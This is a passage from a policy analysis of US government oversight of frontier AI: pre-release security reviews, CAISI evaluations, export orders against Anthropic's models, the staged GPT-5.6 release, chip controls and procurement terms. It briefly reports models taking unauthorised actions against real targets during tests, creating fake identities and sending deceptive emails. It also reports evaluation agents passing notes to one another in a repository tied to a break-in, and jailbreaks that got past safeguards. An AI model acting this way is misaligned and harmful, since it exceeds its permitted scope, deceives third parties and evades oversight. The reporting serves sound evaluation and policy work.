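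The framework excludes open models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington, though a voluntary American procedure could hardly have covered those anyway. A more practical problem is that an American developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, an irreversible step. Few leading companies would give away their main product for that reason alone, so the gap probably matters more for their smaller competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some of these competitors see the exclusion as a disadvantage, because they fear customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

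Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, which none of the three state laws does. But the word might refer to government employees, and even on Nolan's reading, a company could use the model freely until it submitted the model for review.

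Most of what is publicly known about who takes part comes from company announcements. OpenAI worked with the government before the July launch of GPT-5.6, and Google said that month that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both companies did this before the framework was complete. In early September Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has refused, whether officials asked for changes, or whether the NSA treated two similar models alike.

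There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) observes that detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers improve their own systems. A published test also becomes less useful once its questions end up in training data. These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but they don't explain why the public can't see the deadlines, the confidentiality terms or the criteria for choosing partners. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

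An unpublished arrangement also depends heavily on the people who run it. In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor may not honor any informal understanding that a company had with him.

### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

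CAISI began testing frontier models before this process existed, but the order gives it no role of its own. Its parent body, NIST, is only one of several offices that the lead agencies must consult. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

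Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST. With safeguards in place, a model may refuse to write an attack program, and examiners then learn little about what it would do for someone who had defeated those safeguards. The agreements also cover testing after release and in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part. The tests focus mainly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

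Some of the evaluations compare general ability. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro using nine public benchmarks and its own unpublished test, which requires a model to translate command-line tools from one programming language to another.

Other tests measure a particular danger. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI. Its 600 questions concern chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train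 on them.

CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. No statute establishes CAISI, so a president could reorganise or close it without Congress repealing a law.

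By August CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften inconvenient findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. Both could happen, but without published evaluations, nobody outside the government could tell whether a finding had changed.

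### What a few weeks of testing can establish

A short test can show that a model is capable of something dangerous. In April 2026, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It also found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on any harmful request, after six hours of expert work. One success was enough to prove each point, so more weeks of testing would have added little certainty.

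It is much harder to show that a model will *not* do something. Suppose examiners run 3,000 independent trials and never see the model enter a system without permission. If the true rate of such intrusions is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. So at the usual 95% confidence, the examiners can say only that the rate is below about 0.1%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, up to about 1,000 intrusions a day would be consistent with this result. More trials without an intrusion would lower the limit, but only if they resemble what customers do.

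Testers sometimes discover behaviour that they were not looking for, and the tests themselves can endanger outsiders. UK AISI reported that in July Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. According to Nolan, researchers still do not fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the count is a poor guide to how often customers would see the same behaviour.

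Examiners can also run out of time to test the version that will be released. After UK AISI found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration before launch, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word for the version it used. A 30-day window would solve this only if the developer stopped making changes early enough for a second round of tests.

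Even a thorough review before release would come too late to prevent harm during development. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review tied to the release date might not have begun by then. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions immediately before release do not slow or control the development of frontier models.

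### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI needs companies' consent to test their models, and may now need the US government's too. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters got no immediate comment from the White House or either company. According to Mint, an unnamed senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model and that the government wanted to secure American systems first. If a model can find weaknesses in government networks, officials can reasonably want to fix them before anyone abroad gets access to the model.

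It is unclear how much effect the request has had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before release. Anthropic explained that only a set of US organisations had access. However, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it also tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The request may therefore cause delays more often than refusals.

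A delay still matters when the release date is fixed, because each day American officials use leaves British testers with one day less. The public also learns less, since UK AISI has continued to report its findings while CAISI has stopped reporting its own. Anthropic's own assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. That would be a large improvement, although Anthropic cautions that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI had no access to the model before release, so it could not check the result.

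### Is the American scheme voluntary?

A developer that ignores the American process breaks no law. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute, and expects that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit without one. Officials cannot fine a company for skipping the benchmark or releasing its model before the review ends.

Refusing could still have serious consequences for a developer. Two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, reportedly after a warning not to release it without approval. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every later developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the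 same conclusion, calling the scheme "de facto involuntary licensing". It adds that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to pass.

Developers also face indirect pressure to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that if most developers participate, doing so may become the standard of care that others expect of them. A company that had refused would then find it harder to defend itself in court if its model caused harm. The government also has a say in who gets early access, so companies that want to be trusted partners have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

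But the companies' cooperation does not prove that the government coerced them. All five companies with CAISI agreements signed them before the export order, and several have since joined a separate White House accord on internal controls. Just Security argues that leading developers benefit from the arrangement because government involvement lends them legitimacy and helps keep competitors out. An OpenAI executive has said that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. The best evidence of whether participation is voluntary would come from a developer that openly refused to take part, but no such case is publicly known.

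The scheme probably works as a permission system most of the time for the few companies with the most capable closed models. The administration has shown that it can remove a model from the market, and it got OpenAI to restrict a launch just by asking. A company that refuses may avoid a delay of perhaps 30 days, but it risks an order that could arrive without notice and cut off existing customers. The process looks voluntary for everyone else, and many will never be invited.

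Describing the June review as "licensing" overstates the assurance it gives developers, because a developer that completes it could still face an export order the following week.

### Whether a law should require the tests

The strongest argument for a statute is that the government already restricts models without one. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it was using, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. In their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they argued that customers may choose a Chinese model if they cannot predict whether an American one will remain available. They cited a Chinese laboratory's share price, which had roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. Their point about unpredictability is sound, though a single share price is weak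 evidence for it.

A statute could also limit favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving only one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election. Nothing known about the framework would prevent or reveal this. The think tank would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps an override by Congress.

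Much of the technical groundwork exists. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that, although the order rules out licensing, its benchmark is exactly what a workable compulsory system would need. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced such a system on 10 November as the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how it differs from the order:

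| | June 2026 order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
| Dangers examined | Cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities and chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| Substantially modified models | Not mentioned | Reviewed again before deployment |
| Effect of the findings | None stated | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
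| If officials miss the deadline | Not mentioned | The developer may release the model |

The bill would give the government something close to a veto, which raises serious objections. Officials could use a veto to demand changes in what a model says about politics, and a company waiting to release a product would be under great pressure to agree. Just Security warns that making the present process mandatory would further entrench the large companies that helped to design it. A law that blocked publication of a model would probably also face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds.

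Officials will also make mistakes. They may block a harmless model because they would be blamed for approving a dangerous one, while the benefits lost through a delay are hard to see. Or they may approve a dangerous model after a short test, and the developer could then cite the approval in its defense if the model caused harm.

These are good reasons to limit a veto, but weaker reasons to prefer the present arrangement, which constrains officials even less. A sensible statute would let officials hold back a model for a short, fixed period if it posed a type of danger on a published list. Officials would have to give the developer written reasons, and the developer could appeal quickly to a court that can examine classified evidence. Only the test questions and sensitive results would stay secret. Representative Lori Trahan would also put a civilian agency in charge. That should make the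 process easier for the public to question, though the agency would still need the NSA's expertise on cyberattacks.

The bill's rule on missed deadlines protects developers from indefinite delay, but it is safe only if the reviewers have enough staff. If five companies each submitted a model in the same month and the NSA could properly examine only three, the other two could go on sale after 60 days without a completed review. Congress could reduce this risk by paying for more reviewers, or by letting officials ask a court for more time when early tests find something alarming.

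## Export controls and limits on who may use a model

Export controls are mandatory, unlike the review in the June executive order, which developers can decline. The US Commerce Department can tell a single company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence before giving foreigners access to one of its products, and the requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. For years the department used such letters mainly to stop sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment. It first used one to restrict access to a finished AI model on 12 June 2026.

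### What export law covers

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They mostly cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The bureau's *Part 734* applies the regulations to nearly everything in the United States, to American products anywhere and to some foreign products. A foreign product can be covered if controlled American components make up enough of its value (more than 25% for most destinations) or if a factory made it with certain American technology. This is how American officials can control a chip made in Taiwan.

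An item can fall under the regulations without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Items not on the bureau's control list belong to a residual category, and most foreign buyers can get them without a licence.

Export law could matter to a frontier developer in three areas: chips, model weights and technical knowledge, such as the details of how to train a model. Chips are physical goods that have to be shipped, while model weights are a file that a company can send abroad in minutes. Technical knowledge can be exported without leaving the building. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague, the regulations treat this as an export to India. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents,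 and the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The bureau can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an is-informed letter, without publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a broader public rule. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia learned by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and the general rule followed in October.

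### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and the government heard about it.

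The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that officials gave the company only verbal evidence.

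In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

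Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night because it could not tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address gives a rough location, but the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, such as a Canadian student in Boston who may share an address with an American roommate. A payment card does not prove citizenship either. Anthropic might eventually have checked passports, but the order took effect immediately and the company had hundreds of millions of users. Business customers were no easier to screen, since many employ foreigners.

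The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were approved. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

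Anthropic changed the product to get there. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. This blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic made four further commitments:

1. It will give government testers expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
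2. It will quickly tell officials about significant weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

No statute makes these promises enforceable, but the department could send another letter. Officials did not say which of the changes had persuaded them, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time that this was unclear.

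It is also hard to say whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. If so, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, at least for the reported weakness. But Anthropic was testing an accusation against itself, and the government has published no assessment of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, was asked before a House committee in July about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He added that no other department had needed to review the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review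 licence applications, so they would have had more say over an application for a licence under the order than over the order itself.

### Is answering a prompt from abroad an export?

The regulations define an export in two ways that matter here. One is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The other is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A "release" requires either an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. If model weights count as technology, four simple cases come out as follows:

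| Case | What the foreigner receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a customer's server in Germany | The weights | Yes |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa examines the weights in San Francisco | The weights | Yes, a deemed export to India |
| A customer in Toronto asks the model a question | An answer | Only if the answer is itself a controlled item |
| A Canadian in Boston asks the same question | An answer | Only if the answer reveals controlled technology |

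Like the two Canadians, nearly all of Anthropic's foreign customers use a model that stays on a server, and they never see its weights or code.

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the 2018 Act lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services has some factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do. But it knows of no precedent for using that provision against every foreigner, including those who pose no obvious risk of passing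 a model to such services.

Neither provision explains why access to a model counts as an export. The bureau had taken the opposite view of cloud computing in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside the rules if the customer received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the bureau still had them on its website in June.

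Ordinary software provides another comparison. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code", even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that if sharing object code isn't a controlled release despite this possibility, sharing a model's answers shouldn't be one just because someone could learn something about the model from them. The comparison works well for the Canadian in Boston but less well for the customer in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. The argument for that customer has to rely on the simpler point that the model itself never leaves the country.

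The government would probably answer that access gives the technology away through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied capabilities from its models this way. But the order covered both accounts that send millions of automated questions, where the argument has some force, and people who want help with a contract, where it has very little. The bureau also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A distilled model imitates the original's answers without containing its weights.

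Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The law's definition of "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. A working attack program in a model's answer might therefore be controlled technology, and the answer does reach the foreign user. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone make. The argument also supports blocking dangerous answers more than blocking all answers. To justify a complete ban, the department would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous ones, which was the fact in dispute.

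Congress seems to have assumed that existing law does not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to it. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, so the bill alone would not decide a case. A bigger problem for the department is that if remote use of a model is an export of the model, as the department reads the law, then remote use of a controlled chip looks like an export of the chip. The department would then already have had the power to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The House passed its bill largely because the department did not appear to have that power.

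Based on the text, the order looks weak when applied to ordinary questions and easier to defend when applied to answers that contain attack tools. But judges often defer to the government on national security, so Anthropic could not have been sure of winning.

Anthropic never tested the point in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, said the shutdown had cut off its software developers in Canada and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. It also argued that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. That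 protection is part of the law on economic sanctions, so it would be more useful against a future order from the Treasury than against this one.

The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Legion had to show that the department lacked the authority or had violated the Constitution, not just that the order was unreasonable. No judge decided either question. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

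A short order is difficult to challenge. This one lasted 18 days, long enough to damage a business, but courts usually need more time to rule on a new question of law. The department can use the same legal theory again, and the next company will have no precedent to rely on.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model, GPT-5.6, "on par" with Mythos.

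OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview for about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told his staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The limit covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the cheapest version.

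CAISI then ran more tests, and the Commerce Department approved a general release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had been less happy about the customer list, writing that safety testing was not a bad idea but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

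| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release, with immediate effect | Before release |
| Who lost access | Legally foreigners, in practice everyone | Everyone outside the approved group |
| Reasons given | None specific in the letter | Security concerns, according to unnamed sources |
| Penalty for refusal | Criminal and civil | None stated |
| Appeal | A licence application, or a difficult lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal |
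| Publicity | A private letter, which Bloomberg published four days later | A leaked memo, then the company's own announcement |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days |

The request disrupted customers less, because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. But OpenAI also kept American companies in the United States waiting because the White House had asked it to, and an export order cannot lawfully stop such companies from using an American model.

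A request is even harder to challenge than an order. After Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, lawyers could compare its wording with the regulations, and Legion could ask a judge to cancel a specific order. But a bank that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and was not on the list had no decision to contest and no criteria to meet. Its competitor might already have been using the model for two weeks. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, made the same complaint about the Mythos list, telling Reuters that nobody knew how the government picked the companies.

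OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but Kessler later linked such cooperation to the threat of an order. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the process in the June order.

The practice continued after both cases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report from July that partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

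### American controls on chips

Export controls have had a larger and more lasting effect on chips than on models. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Its main measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores

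990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, which officials would normally refuse. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400. In April 2025 the department told the company that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter. The administration reversed that decision in July. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

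A January 2026 rule put that decision into the regulations. Officials now consider applications for China case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data in and out of memory, is below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, but Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, which is too high. The seller must have the chips tested in the United States and may send China at most half as much of a product as it sells to American customers. This control is much looser than the 2023 one, but it still prevents the newest chips from being sold legally to China.

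The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide system of chip export controls. About 18 close allies could have bought chips freely, China and similar countries would have remained banned, and most others would have had a quota. The standard quota was 790 million points of processing performance per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published weights.

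The clause on weights was so broad that it could have applied to a model that a foreign company trained in its own country, because the data centre used controlled American chips, and to later versions that somebody else had fine-tuned. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but the bureau's published regulations still contained the clause in April 2026. The department did not rely on the clause against Anthropic, perhaps because the department had publicly condemned the rule for stifling innovation.

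Some companies smuggle chips past the current controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Chinese developers can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which is generally legal as long as remote access does not count as an export. Chinese companies that are not on the bureau's blacklist can often buy less advanced equipment without a licence. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that the bureau had added no one to that list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the same time, the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

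The controls still matter because China cannot yet make enough good chips. A developer with fewer chips can train a strong model, as DeepSeek has done, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

### China's draft controls

China is also preparing to control AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft therefore would not restrict the kind of access that Lutnick tried to control in his letter. A Chinese developer could let customers in Brazil use a restricted model online without a licence, but might need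 one to install the model in a Brazilian data centre.

The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so foreigners could keep using the weights that DeepSeek has published. The exemption would not cover a new model until its developer published it. The ministry proposes simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that officials would at least hear about an important model before its weights were released. They could hold back the release by delaying or refusing the licence.

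The ministry has said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The list would also help the government keep valuable technology and companies in the country. If the list names AI agents, officials would have a clearer basis for objecting to future deals like Meta's purchase of Manus. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, so they cannot wait for the final version before they adjust.

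## Government purchasing and contract terms

Governments are also customers of AI companies, so they can set conditions on their purchases without passing a law. An agency can decide which suppliers are eligible, write duties into a contract, and test a product before accepting it. These conditions are weaker than a statute because a developer can avoid them by not selling to the government. But an agency can adopt them within months and doesn't need 60 votes in the US Senate.

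The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used all four methods on Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain federal contracts on security grounds.

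### When a contract changes the whole company

Many contract terms affect only the government's version of a model. National security agencies use Claude Gov, a separate set of models. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence. Its ordinary commercial rules were stricter, and the government's terms did not change them.

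A developer that receives a new demand from an agency can apply it to every customer, build a separate version, or turn down the business. Suppose, for illustration, that a contract brings in $100 million a year and a separate version would cost $30 million a year. The developer will apply the agency's rule to everyone if that would cost $10 million, but will build the separate version if it would cost $500 million in lost sales. Purchasing power therefore probably changes a whole product mainly when the change is cheap. A developer can easily confine a rule about data storage to one customer, but a rule about training is harder to confine because developers usually train one expensive base model for everybody.

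Direct contracts are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. OpenAI, Google and xAI also received Pentagon contracts in 2025, each with a $200 million ceiling. Even if OpenAI collected the full amount in one year, it would equal 0.4% of the roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue that Fortune reported for the end of November 2026. Anthropic's ceiling averages $100 million a year, which is less than one day of its recent spending on computing and infrastructure.

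Exclusion threatens much more money, because it can drive away a company's other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Over a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, and the worst did not happen. Investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion by September, a figure that appeals judges cited, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

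### Rules for civilian agencies

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke AI". The order directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office has issued three memoranda that turn this order and earlier policy into instructions for agencies.

| Rule | What it means for a supplier |
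|---|---|
| Executive order on "unbiased AI" (July 2025) | Its model must give accurate answers and must not have hidden ideological judgements built in. It pays to remove the model if the agency ends the contract over a breach |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | No direct duties, but agencies must test and monitor "high-impact" uses and will want documents that help them |
| Memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | It may not train commercial models on an agency's private data without consent, and must let the agency move its data to a competitor |
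| Memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | It must supply a usage policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, added its own contract clause for language models in autumn 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it applies when the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI for office work. As FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe the clause, a supplier must:

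- make reasonable efforts to train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity
- give the agency practical ways to oversee the model and intervene, including a summary of the steps that the system records when it reasons or acts as an agent
- report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours, with daily updates afterwards
- tell the agency within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance
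- disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request
- keep government data out of training unless the contract allows it

The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use of the model at any time.

The seven-day notice is unusually useful for safety because none of the three state laws requires a developer to tell its customers when it loosens a model's safeguards. If the government and the public use the same model, officials would learn of a change that affects everyone, although they would not have to tell the public. But the duty covers only changes, so a model that had poor safeguards from the start would never trigger it.

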